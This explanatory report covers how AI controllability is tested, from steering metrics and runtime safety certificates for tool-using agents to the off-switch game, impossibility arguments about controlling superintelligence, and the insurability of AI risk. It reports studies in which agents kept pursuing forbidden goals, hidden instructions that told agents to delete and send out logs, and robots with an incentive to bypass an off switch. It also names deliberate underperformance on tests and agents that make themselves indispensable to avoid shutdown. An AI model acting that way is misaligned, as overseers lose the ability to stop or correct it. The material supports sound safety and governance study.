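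Their λ-robust reachable set is the α-controllable set under another name. For a context c₀ drawn at random from the possible openings,

R_λ = {y : Pr[y is reachable from c₀] ≥ 1 − λ}

They also describe a more forgiving estimate, which keeps a target if at least a share 1 − λ of the sampled contexts reach it. This fits the definition better than a strict intersection, but they combine it with the sample-size formula for the strict version. With λ = 0.1 and 64 contexts, a target that only 85 percent of contexts can reach would wrongly pass about one time in seven, while the strict version would almost never keep it.

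Amo Alonso and Pavone use Cheng and colleagues' data on the formality of Gemma3-4B's outputs as their example. After five turns of feedback without worked examples, the 0.1-controllable set covered barely half the range. They describe the other half as certified unreachable and write that no permitted sequence of inputs can push the model there. But with five examples in the first request, the same model covered the whole range. The test without examples therefore showed only that one style of request, with one form of feedback, rarely or never led the model to the other half.

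The difference matters because Amo Alonso and Pavone recommend such certificates to regulators, on the grounds that they hold "independent of any particular prompt distribution". But Cheng and colleagues say the same method's guarantees apply only to the chosen inputs, starting prompts and measuring rule, and they are right, since p is a probability under those inputs. A certificate should therefore state all three, and a new prompt template should require a new test.

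An auditor can also search for prompts that produce a target output instead of sampling at random. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of earlier work, explains that optimised prompts give a lower bound on the reachable set, because each success proves that an output is reachable. A failed search doesn't prove that an output is unreachable, and longer inputs can widen the set. The review also describes a mathematical upper bound, but only for self-attention, which is one component of a language model.

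### Side effects of steering

Measuring one attribute at a time can hide changes in others. A user who asks for a more formal letter may get one that is also twice as long. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, by asking them to rewrite texts. It scored reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length together, each from 0 to 1, and separated two kinds of error.

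Suppose a user wants a text 0.3 harder to read, with nothing else changed. The model makes it 0.2 harder and also 0.2 shorter.

Miscalibration = 0.1 / 0.3 ≈ 0.33

Side effects = 0.2 / √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.71

Miscalibration is the shortfall divided by the change requested. The side-effect score is the unwanted change divided by the total change, measured as a straight-line distance. The lowest median side-effect score in the tests was 0.718, from Llama 3.3. Larger models were less miscalibrated, but their side effects remained high. Telling a model to leave everything else alone helped little. Generating many rewrites and choosing the best helped more, but required running the model many times. The tested models are now dated, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the test would still catch errors that a single-attribute controllability score misses.

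Real requirements are also harder to measure than output length. A bank may want its chatbot to explain a loan without misleading anyone, and no simple metric captures whether it does. If another AI model scores the explanations, its mistakes become part of the controllability estimate.

### When reaching an output is the danger

It is better if users can steer a model to a wider range of formality, but the developer wants no user to be able to get instructions for making a weapon. The same responsiveness to prompts can help both an authorised user and an attacker, so a single controllability score would combine useful control with dangerous control. A regulator needs separate figures for how reliably authorised people get the outputs they need and how easily anyone can get forbidden ones.

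The intersection of the reachable sets is suitable for measuring the benefit of controllability, but not the hazard. If a dangerous answer is reachable from only 5 percent of starting prompts, the 0.1-controllable set excludes it, which makes the model look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one starting prompt that works. For harmful outputs, an auditor should therefore take the union of the reachable sets, which includes every output reachable from at least one starting prompt.

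The auditor should also choose different inputs for each test. Ordinary requests are suitable for testing whether a bank's staff can get a plain explanation. To test for forbidden answers, the auditor should add attack prompts and automated searches. Even if none of these inputs produces a forbidden answer, the result supports only an upper limit on how often such inputs succeed.

### Agents that act over many steps

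A test of whether a user can steer an agent has to cover the agent's actions as well as its final message, because an agent can delete the wrong files and still write an impeccable message. In *Position*, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) define controllability as whether explicit signals can reliably halt, override, redirect or constrain a running system without spoiling its ordinary work. They gave agents built with OpenClaw and GPT-5.2 900 high-risk tasks, each with a restriction. The agents continued along the forbidden path in 63 percent of cases, and two kinds of add-on safeguards reduced this only to 58 and 59 percent. Often an agent acknowledged the restriction but kept working towards the forbidden goal, so a test of its wording would have overestimated control. The researchers built the tasks from attack prompts, so these are not failure rates for everyday use.

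Small risks also add up. If each step has at least a probability p of going wrong given that nothing has gone wrong so far, then, as *TRACE* (2026) derives for conversations, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is at least

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step will fail at least 18 percent of the time on a task that takes 200 steps. A real agent's risk also changes as it works. For example, an agent becomes more dangerous when it gains permission to delete files that it could previously only read.

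Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, measure the risk state by state.

1. An engineer describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files and whether someone has confirmed the task. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. Logs record how often each action in each state led to each next state. From these counts, the researchers calculate a range of plausible probabilities. An action nobody has observed in a state gets the widest possible range.
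3. They work backwards from the end of the task. With k steps left, the risk in state s is that of the most dangerous permitted action:

   Vₖ(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

P is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a. V is 1 once irreversible harm has occurred and 0 after a safe halt. The method uses the worst values of P that are consistent with the logs. A filter then forbids actions one at a time until the risk from the starting state is below a chosen limit.

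The calculation assumes the worst permitted choice at every step, so the limit holds for any model behind the filter, and a company can replace the model without recalculating. It also handles unseen events more safely than a controllability estimate does. A comparison filter treated unobserved outcomes as impossible and certified zero risk, but an adversarial program then caused harm every time.

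Baheri and Wei tested their filter on a scripted agent and small Qwen2.5 models in a simulated file system. Some episodes contained a hidden instruction to delete and send out production logs. Without the filter, between 0 and 84.7 percent of episodes were unsafe, depending on the agent. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, completed 55.3 percent of its tasks with or without the filter. A smaller model's completion rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent with the filter, because after an action was blocked, the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

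The guarantee depends on the engineer choosing the right facts. When the researchers removed the fact about confirmation, the remaining facts no longer predicted what would happen next in four of the seven situations that a statistical check could test. Passing that check doesn't prove the list of facts is complete. An agent with email, a browser and a company's bank account would need a much longer list than a file system with six commands, and each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states that need data.

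Baheri and Wei also assume that halting a system always leaves it safe, which is false for an agent interrupted halfway through a bank transfer. An assessor would have to interrupt the agent in each state, using the control points its supervisor would have in practice, and count how often it reaches a safe state before the harm becomes irreversible.

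## Whether control shown in tests holds for more capable systems

A test of control applies only to the system tested, the people supervising it and the situation they faced. Developers then release a more capable model, and organisations give it more work. Whether the earlier result is still relevant depends partly on why people want control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what people can still achieve, whereas the tests described so far measure control over a machine. It defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, a gambler doesn't control a lottery, because nobody can win one reliably without cheating, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

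### Conditions for reaching a goal

Chin and colleagues give four conditions for control. Suppose a hospital uses AI to sort its scans and wants a radiologist to read every urgent one within an hour.

| Condition | In the hospital | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| People can set goals and change them | Managers cut the limit to 30 minutes for suspected strokes | Time until the whole department works to the new limit |
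| A working control loop of sensing, deciding and intervening | Staff notice a delay, choose a response and reroute scans | Share of planted delays that staff correct in time |
| Requisite variety: enough capacity to handle whatever gets in the way | A winter surge coincides with a network fault | Share of such disturbances during which the hospital still meets its limit |
| Goal alignment: the parts work towards the goal of the whole | The AI's own target is to clear the queue quickly | How often the AI meets its target while the hospital misses its limit |

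A stop button is only one way to intervene, so it covers a small part of this table. Suppose the hospital reads 97 percent of urgent scans in time with the AI but only 60 percent without it, because it has let radiologists go. Even if the button works perfectly, pressing it means giving up the hospital's goal for urgent scans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem, in which an organisation keeps the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. A regulator using this definition would ask for the 60 percent figure as well as the stopping time.

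People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. One of Chin and colleagues' examples is a court that can no longer do its job because it is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Oversight capacity that is sufficient today may also fall short later. A team that can investigate 500 alarms a day can keep up with a fleet of agents that raises 400, but not if the company triples the fleet.

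The definition has a weakness as a deployment condition, because it lets whoever sets the goal decide what "plausibly" and "reliably" mean. A company could count as in control just by setting easy goals. Control is also defined relative to a person or group, so a developer may be in control of its goals while the hospital's patients are not in control of theirs. The regulator would have to specify whose goals count and how often they must be met.

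### The off-switch game

All of this assumes that the system lets people intervene. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would have a reason to do so. In their model, a robot wants to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human either allow it or press the off switch.

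Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +20 or −10 to the human, and switching the system off is worth 0. A human who never misjudges the action allows it if it is worth +20 and blocks it if it is worth −10.

Acting at once = ½ × 20 + ½ × (−10) = 5

Switching off = 0

Deferring = ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 = 10

The robot does best by deferring, because the human's decision tells it something it didn't know. If π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to defer is

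Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the values the robot thinks U might have. Here Δ is 10 − 5 = 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is perfectly rational, Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate ε, whether the action is good or bad, then

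Deferring = ½ × 20(1 − ε) + ½ × (−10)ε = 10 − 15ε

This is more than 5 only when ε is below one third. Above that, the robot serves the human better by ignoring the switch. The original paper instead assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake, but it reaches the same kind of limit. Its example is a driverless car that shouldn't give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool.

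The calculation becomes more worrying when the robot grows more confident. Let q be the probability it assigns to the action being good. For any q above one third, it prefers deferring to acting only if

ε < (1 − q) / (1 + q)

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate below which it defers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A robot that is 50 percent confident defers to a supervisor who errs 10 percent of the time, but a robot with the same aim that is 90 percent confident does not. If a more capable successor is also more confident, people who rely on a test of the older model may therefore wrongly expect the successor to defer.

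In the model, bypassing the supervisor is not a serious problem if the robot's confidence is justified. At 90 percent confidence, acting is worth 17 to the human and deferring is worth 16.1. A robot that is wrongly sure of itself is dangerous, and a supervisor may be unable to tell that its confidence is unjustified. Designers could build in extra doubt, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies is less useful, and that the loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

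### What the result depends on

The off-switch game's result depends mostly on the robot's good intentions. A machine with a fixed goal of its own learns nothing from a shutdown and only loses by it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that almost any settled goal gives a capable agent a reason to make human overrides less likely. The exception is an agent that treats an override as evidence about its goal or as a correction of its own mistakes, which is the kind of agent the off-switch game assumes. The game shows why such an agent would defer, but not how to train or recognise one.

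The human's choice must also be the robot's only source of further information, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. The better a robot is at investigating by itself, the less reason it has to defer to the human. Suppose it could disable the switch, investigate and judge the action with a 5 percent error rate. Its expected value would be 10 − 15 × 0.05 = 9.25, compared with 8.5 from deferring to a human who errs 10 percent of the time.

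The value of switching off can change too. *Human Control* (2023) distinguishes obedience, where the agent shuts down on request, from vigilance, where the human makes the request whenever it is needed. An agent can satisfy both and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. In the example, if the agent has taken over so much work that switching it off is worth −15 instead of 0, even a perfect supervisor will allow the action worth −10, because switching the agent off would be worse. An off-switch test would not detect this problem, because the switch would still work and the agent would still shut down on request.

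Supervisors may also get worse at their job. According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot has less incentive to permit a shutdown when it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Passi (2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills overseers need, though this is a position paper and does not establish how large the effect is. If Passi is right, overseers will make more errors, and the more certain a system is of what they want, the more those errors will reduce its incentive to permit a shutdown.

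### Arguments that control must fail

Some researchers think that people cannot control systems far more capable than themselves, however good the tests. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) reasons from the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks humanity will eventually have to face it. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* argues that meaningful control requires people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. It argues that all five would be essentially unattainable with a superintelligence.

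Aguirre starts from the premise that control is a conflict, because it restrains a system from doing what it would otherwise do, and argues that people would lose to a system that is faster and better at strategy. Yampolskiy quotes a reply from the AI researchers Everitt and Hutter, who accept that control may be nearly impossible if the system is far more capable than people and is trying to escape, but point out that its designers choose its goals. Their reply holds only if designers can reliably give a system the goals they choose, and the evidence from 2026 is not encouraging.

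Others doubt that a system with the wrong goals would fight at all. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that it would more likely cooperate with people or avoid them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that a capable agent might choose to accept correction because human trust is useful to it. Either outcome would be welcome, but neither amounts to control, because the system would behave this way only as long as doing so served its goals. *Cognitive Comparability* also warns that even successful emergency powers, such as those of Roman dictators, tended to expand when the restraints on them weakened.

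Even a system with good goals might be too fast for people to direct. Aguirre compares people to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed. During the executive's five-day working week, the company gets through 250 working days, or about a year, so by the time a report arrives, the decision it describes is long past.

The best response to the risk that control won't hold for more capable systems is to slow down the actions that matter. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that the danger lies in how much critical infrastructure a system controls, and that compulsory authorisation steps remove the largest share of the advantage from the most intelligent systems. Suppose a project takes people 130 days, made up of 100 days of work and ten approvals of three days each. An AI that works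 100 times faster needs 1 day for the work but the same 30 days for approvals, so its speed advantage falls from 100-fold to about fourfold.

This reply is stronger than the others because it doesn't rely on the system's goodwill. But the paper supports it with a simulation. A delay also helps only if the system can't bypass it and the people approving each step understand what they approve. Aguirre expects competition to push companies towards delegating more, and the approvals would be an obvious thing to cut.

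Yampolskiy also argues that no way of dividing decisions between people and an AI system provides both control and safety. If people decide, their mistakes and malice make the system unsafe, and if the machine decides, people are not in control. He illustrates the options with a passenger in a driverless car. When the passenger tells it to stop, a car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, the car acts without an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

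The two middle options in his own example seem to provide a good deal of both, since the passenger decides whether to stop and the car chooses a safe place. A commenter on *Limits to the controllability of AGI*, a forum post with a similar argument, objected that ruling out two extremes doesn't show that nothing between them can work. Passengers in a superintelligent car might eventually defer to it on everything, but this is an unproven prediction about people.

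*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) gives a mathematical version of the argument, based on the proof that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will ever finish running. If a checker could tell whether any program would harm people, it could be given a program that first runs some other program to the end and then causes harm. The checker's verdict would reveal whether the other program finishes. No checker can do that in every case, so a perfect checker can't exist.

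The proof is sound, but it concerns a checker that must judge every possible program. A regulator can refuse any system that its checker can't decide about, and Yampolskiy himself notes that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. It is harder to say whether a powerful general-purpose system could ever pass such a check. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* also sets a very high standard. It argues against "complete control", meaning full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements. People don't have complete control over hospitals or armies either, and Chin and colleagues observe that a shepherd with a dog controls the flock without controlling every sheep.

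Yampolskiy argues that partial safety isn't enough when extinction is possible. But a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe is far better than 1 in 10, even though neither is complete safety. Aguirre allows that formally verified systems might stay under control if they were developed with extreme care and made more capable only gradually, though this would require reversing current practice almost completely. The proofs that the Future of Life Institute wants for its strictest tier would be a step in that direction.

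None of these arguments proves that control must fail, but that isn't enough to meet a deployment condition, which requires the developer to show that control works. According to these arguments, an old test is most likely to mislead if the system has since become able to outplan its supervisors, too fast for them to keep up with, or too useful to switch off.

### What one successful stop is worth

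In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. That September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, published a brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. According to the panel, stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of agents, particularly as agents become more capable, harder to monitor and better at hiding what they do.

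The panel does not predict a severe loss of control. According to its page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief estimates neither the probability nor the timing of such a loss. The panel also does not treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. Statistical grounds alone justify that caution, because by the formula for clean tests, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95 percent, and only for further trials of the same kind.

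The panel's immediate lesson from the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. The cybersecurity and AI safety communities have tended to divide along these lines. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) look for a middle ground between them.

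How long a successful test result stays valid depends on which of the two explanations is right. If poor security was the cause, a repaired network may stay safe until somebody changes it or an agent finds another way through. But if the training was the cause, the problem could return with every newly trained model. A regulator who can't tell which explanation is right should assume the result stays valid for the shorter period.

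### Giving results a date and a range

A control result should come with an expiry date and the range of capabilities it covers. For example, METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk mainly because the models had limited abilities.

The UN panel's earlier report gives some idea of how quickly a test result might become outdated. According to Le Poidevin, a journalist who covered the report, the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, complexity would grow to between 3.3 and 8 times its starting level in a year, so an annual certificate could cover systems far more capable than any the assessor tested. If certificates expired after four months, complexity would only about double in that time, even at the faster rate.

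A date alone is not enough, because a much stronger model may arrive the week after the test. A range alone is not enough either, because even if a model's weights stay the same for a year, its deployer may have added tools, attackers may have found new tricks, and supervisors may have lost practice. A certificate could combine the two as follows.

| Entry | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| System | Model version 4, with access to email and payments |
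| Capability range | Completes no more than half of test tasks that take a skilled person eight hours; cannot evade the monitor in dedicated tests |
| Conditions | At most 50 agents at once; supervisors catch at least 80 percent of planted errors |
| Result | Reached a safe state within 60 seconds in all 299 drills |
| Expiry | After four months, or as soon as the system or its use goes outside the range or conditions |

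Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly ask that any answer about control include a date and a number that somebody else can measure. They call a stop authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". A stop authority tested only on a weaker model is likewise still a claim when applied to a more capable one.

A developer could test its controls in advance against a stronger model than the one it plans to deploy, such as an unreleased one, to extend the range of capability the tests cover. If the controls contain the stronger model, the developer has some reason to trust them with the weaker one. This depends on measuring capability correctly, and a model that deliberately underperforms would appear to be within the tested range when it is not.

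Control can also fail abruptly, so a trend in test results may not hold beyond the tested range. In the off-switch game, a robot whose supervisor errs 10 percent of the time defers to the supervisor at 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent confidence, but bypasses the supervisor at 82 percent. Passing tests at the first four levels would give no warning of the failure, so permission should stop at the highest capability the assessor has tested.

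## The criteria for an insurable risk, applied to AI

Even a system that passes every test of control will sometimes cause losses. Insurance spreads the cost across many policyholders, who each pay a small, known premium so that none has to bear a large, unpredictable loss alone.

Suppose 10,000 firms use AI to answer customers' questions, and each has a 1 in 100 chance per year of a claim that costs $200,000.

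Expected loss per firm = 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000

An insurer that charged $2,000 would cover its claims on average but have nothing left for staff, profit or reserves. Insurers therefore add a loading, say $1,000, for a premium of $3,000. Firms may accept this because a $200,000 bill could put them out of business.

Pooling makes the insurer's costs far more predictable than any one firm's. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and will usually see between 80 and 120. Those claims would cost $16 million to $24 million, compared with $30 million in premiums. The insurer holds capital, which is money that investors put at risk, to cover worse years. Investors want a return on that money, so a risk that requires more capital also requires a higher premium.

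### The nine criteria and the verdicts on generative AI

Berliner's nine criteria test whether a risk suits this arrangement. Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015), in *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, describe them in three groups. Actuarial criteria concern the losses, market criteria concern the terms of cover, and societal criteria concern law and public values.

The Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies, published in October 2025 *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which assesses generative AI against the criteria. It gives each criterion one of three grades under traditional insurance models: minimal challenges, some challenges or a violation of insurability. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

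| Group | Criterion | What it requires | AI example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses occur by chance and independently, with a probability insurers can estimate | A chatbot gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks about refunds | No violation |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The worst event would not bankrupt the insurer | Faulty AI-written code stops payments at thousands of firms on the same day | Violation |
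| Actuarial | Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | A biased hiring tool leads to lawsuits by whole groups of applicants | Violation |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Enough similar losses occur for insurers to learn from them | Few agents have ever sent a company's payroll to a fraudster | No violation |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | The client doesn't know far more about the risk than the insurer does | A clinic's doctors have quietly stopped checking AI-written notes | Violation |
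| Market | Adequate premium | The price covers losses and costs, and clients can afford it | A two-person start-up cannot afford cover for its tutoring app | No violation |
| Market | Acceptable cover limit | The maximum payout is high enough to be worth buying | A bank that fears a $50 million claim over AI lending can buy only $2 million of cover | No violation |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | A company wants cover for deepfakes that it makes to defame people | No violation |
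| Societal | Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear enough to write a policy | Courts have yet to settle who is liable when an AI-written story copies a novel | No violation |

Jia and colleagues describe some difficulty with all nine criteria, even those marked "no violation". They are most hopeful about loss frequency, because they expect enough losses in the medium term for insurers to learn from.

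*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, lists different failures in its summary, naming loss frequency where the Geneva Association has average loss. Its main text gives the correct three and counts five of the other criteria as posing some challenges and one as posing minimal challenges. Confusing the two criteria matters because a shortage of claims can resolve with time alone. More claims would help insurers estimate a large average loss, but they wouldn't make it smaller.

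CSIS calls its own grading subjective, and its verdict on average loss is probably the most debatable. It supports that verdict with a list of losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars, over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and it attributes them all to a system confidently generating false content. But a copyright settlement is a different kind of loss from a chatbot's mistake, and the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost, also on the list, was a fraud carried out with a deepfake. A motor insurer wouldn't calculate one average for minor scrapes and fuel tanker explosions. Insurers that priced these AI losses separately might find that several have a moderate average.

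### What 600 insurance buyers said

The Geneva Association also surveyed 100 businesses in each of China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US in February 2025. More than 90 percent saw a need for insurance against generative AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more for it. Based on the report's charts, the trade magazine Carrier Management (2025) wrote that about half would add 10 to 20 percent to their organisation's insurance costs, and more than 15 percent would add over 20 percent. Fewer than 40 percent of firms with up to 20 employees would pay at least 10 percent more. Buyers most wanted to cover cybersecurity risk, followed by liability to customers and suppliers.

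These figures probably overstate demand among businesses in general. The survey included only respondents whose organisations already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance within the previous three years. Respondents also did not have to pay the higher premiums they said they would accept, and Jia and colleagues call the stated willingness to pay surprisingly high. More than 60 percent of the medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing policies already covered generative AI, so some may have offered to pay for cover they thought they already had.

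Strong demand alone doesn't make a risk insurable. A firm that spends $100,000 a year on insurance and would pay 10 percent more for AI coverage is offering an extra $10,000 a year. Whether any insurer would cover the firm's AI risks for that amount depends on how the firm uses AI, which the insurer may be unable to check.

### What the insurer can't see

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Suppose a lender uses AI to approve loans. Paying an employee to review the decisions costs $30,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 3 percent to 1 percent.

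Saving in expected loss = (0.03 − 0.01) × $2,000,000 = $40,000

Without insurance, the review is worth its cost. If an insurer covers 90 percent of any claim, the lender's own share of the saving falls to $4,000, and it has a financial reason to drop the review. With a share *s* of the loss covered, the lender gains from reviewing only when

(1 − s) × $40,000 > $30,000, which means s < 25%

An insurer that can't check whether the reviews take place would have to leave three quarters of the loss with the lender. In practice the effect is often weaker, because firms also worry about their reputation and next year's premium. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, also treat the effect as a question of public policy, because insurance could encourage reckless use of AI.

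Adverse selection begins before anyone signs a policy, because the clients with the most to gain from insurance are often the riskiest. Suppose half of lenders review their AI's decisions and have expected losses of $20,000 a year, while the other half don't and have expected losses of $60,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges the average, $40,000. The careful lenders would pay at most $30,000, so they decline. The remaining clients cost the insurer an average of $60,000 each, so it has to raise its premium above $60,000. The careful lenders stay uninsured, although they would have paid up to $10,000 more than their claims cost on average.

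In the survey, firms that used generative AI more often, or that had suffered severe failures with it, wanted insurance more, which hints at adverse selection. But an insurer can ask how often a client uses AI and charge accordingly. Selection hurts the insurer only when it can't observe the difference in risk or isn't allowed to price it.

Insurers currently know little about how their clients use AI. CSIS cites a mid-2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which found that "insurers are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little data about it when they write policies. Even a diligent insurer may struggle to track how clients use AI, since a client can remove a human reviewer or change an AI tool's permissions the day after the policy begins.

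*AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models moral hazard mathematically. A company decides how much effort to put into improving its diagnostic AI. The insurer sees the resulting losses but not the effort, so it looks for a premium and a share of losses to cover that leave the company a reason to keep improving the AI. To find these terms, the insurer must already know how likely each loss is at each level of effort, and it lacks this information for a new AI product.

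A more direct solution is to let insurers observe the hidden behaviour. Jia and colleagues suggest that policies require audits of models, outside certification or regular reports. In the lending example, an insurer that could verify the reviews could offer full cover on condition that they continue, and charge careful lenders less. CSIS considers information asymmetry the most fundamental of the three failures and argues that correcting it would make the other two easier to fix. This seems right for pricing one client, but better information does less about a fault that affects thousands of clients at once, because an insurer can know everything about each of them and still be unable to pay them all.

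### When many firms rely on one model

Let each of *n* equal policies have a yearly loss with standard deviation σ, which measures how widely the loss varies around its average. Let ρ be the correlation between the losses on any two policies, which is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together.

The variance, or squared standard deviation, of the total loss has *n* terms of σ², one for each policy, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair of policies. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss:

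[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

The standard deviation of the average loss is therefore

σ√((1 − ρ)/n + ρ)

Adding policies shrinks the first term under the root but not the second, ρ, so the standard deviation never falls below σ√ρ, however large the pool. The results for 10,000 policies are as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the average loss | Number of independent policies that would pool risk equally well |
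|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01σ | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.03σ | 909 |
| 0.01 | 0.10σ | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.22σ | 20 |

If the losses on any two policies have a correlation of only 0.05, 10,000 policies spread risk no better than 20 independent ones. Expanding the pool from 100 policies to 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the average loss per policy only from 0.24σ to 0.22σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the loss on a single policy.

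A correlation of about 0.05 could arise among the 10,000 firms with AI that answers customers if they all used the same model and, in one year out of 100 on average, something went badly wrong with it. In such a year, 23 percent of the firms would face a claim, compared with 0.78 percent in every other year. Each firm's chance of a claim, averaged over all years, would still be 1 percent, and its expected loss would still be $2,000.

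| | Ordinary year | Failure year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99% | 1% |
| Number of claims | 78 | 2,300 |
| Cost of claims | $15.6 million | $460 million |
| Premiums at $3,000 | $30 million | $30 million |

In a failure year, the insurer would be $430 million short. If it held that much capital and investors wanted an 8 percent annual return on it, each policy would cost another $3,440, more than the original premium. There is also a 90 percent chance that ten years of claims would include no failure year, and the business would then look so profitable that the insurer might mistakenly cut its price.

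Losses from a shared model become correlated when an event raises the rate of losses at every firm at once, such as a faulty update, an attack that works on every copy, or a court ruling that makes a common use unlawful. If a chatbot instead misleads one customer in 10,000 at every firm, year after year, the insurer can predict the claims and charge for them. Conventional software has the same weakness, and CSIS gives the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as an example. CSIS also quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers can't afford an AI provider's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

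*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* reaches a similar conclusion after comparing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements and sets of exclusions. It treats reliance on a few foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, as the clearest new limit on insurability. It also makes independence of losses a separate criterion, which seems better than including it under randomness, as Berliner's list does. The Geneva Association counts correlated losses towards generative AI's violation of the maximum possible loss criterion, so a reader who saw only its verdicts could conclude that generative AI has no serious problem with independence.

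An insurer can reduce the problem by spreading its clients across models. If the 10,000 firms were divided equally among four models that never failed together, and the correlation within each group were still 0.05, the standard deviation would fall from 0.22σ to 0.11σ. But the insurer would have to know which model each client used, including models inside software from other suppliers. The four models might also share a weakness, such as reliance on the same cloud provider.

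Correlation also means that a safer technology can be harder to insure. In the figures Ge and Zhu use, an AI system reads a CT scan in 0.744 minutes on average and a doctor takes 3.623, so 100 machines running the system do the work of about 487 doctors. The doctors will make different mistakes at different times, so an insurer can pool the risks. A fault in the shared software would affect patients at all 100 machines. Even if the software made fewer errors than the doctors over the long run, its bad years could be much worse. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat insurability as a measure of safety, because a product that fails often may still be easy to insure if the losses are small and predictable.

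### Three meanings of "uninsurable"

When insurers call an AI risk uninsurable, they may mean that they have no data to price it with. *Some Thoughts on Uncertainty, the Transfer of Knowledge and Insurability* (Berliner, 1984) distinguishes between uncertainty due to ignorance and uncertainty due to events being unpredictable in principle. Missing data is a form of ignorance, so the uncertainty it causes can diminish. Suppose an insurer has covered 300 firms for a year without a claim. By the formula for clean tests, it can rule out only annual claim rates above about 1 percent. If a claim would cost $2 million, the expected loss per firm could be anywhere from almost nothing to $20,000 a year, and a cautious insurer will charge for the upper end or decline.

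More years of claims data would narrow that range if the product stayed the same. But when a developer replaces the model, the insurer can't be sure that the earlier data still applies. Testing can supply evidence sooner. Frank Schmid of the reinsurer Gen Re, quoted by Jia and colleagues, argues that insurers can evaluate an AI application by how well it predicts, even if nobody understands how it works. Tests can show how often a system makes mistakes, but not how many of the people affected will sue or what a court will award.

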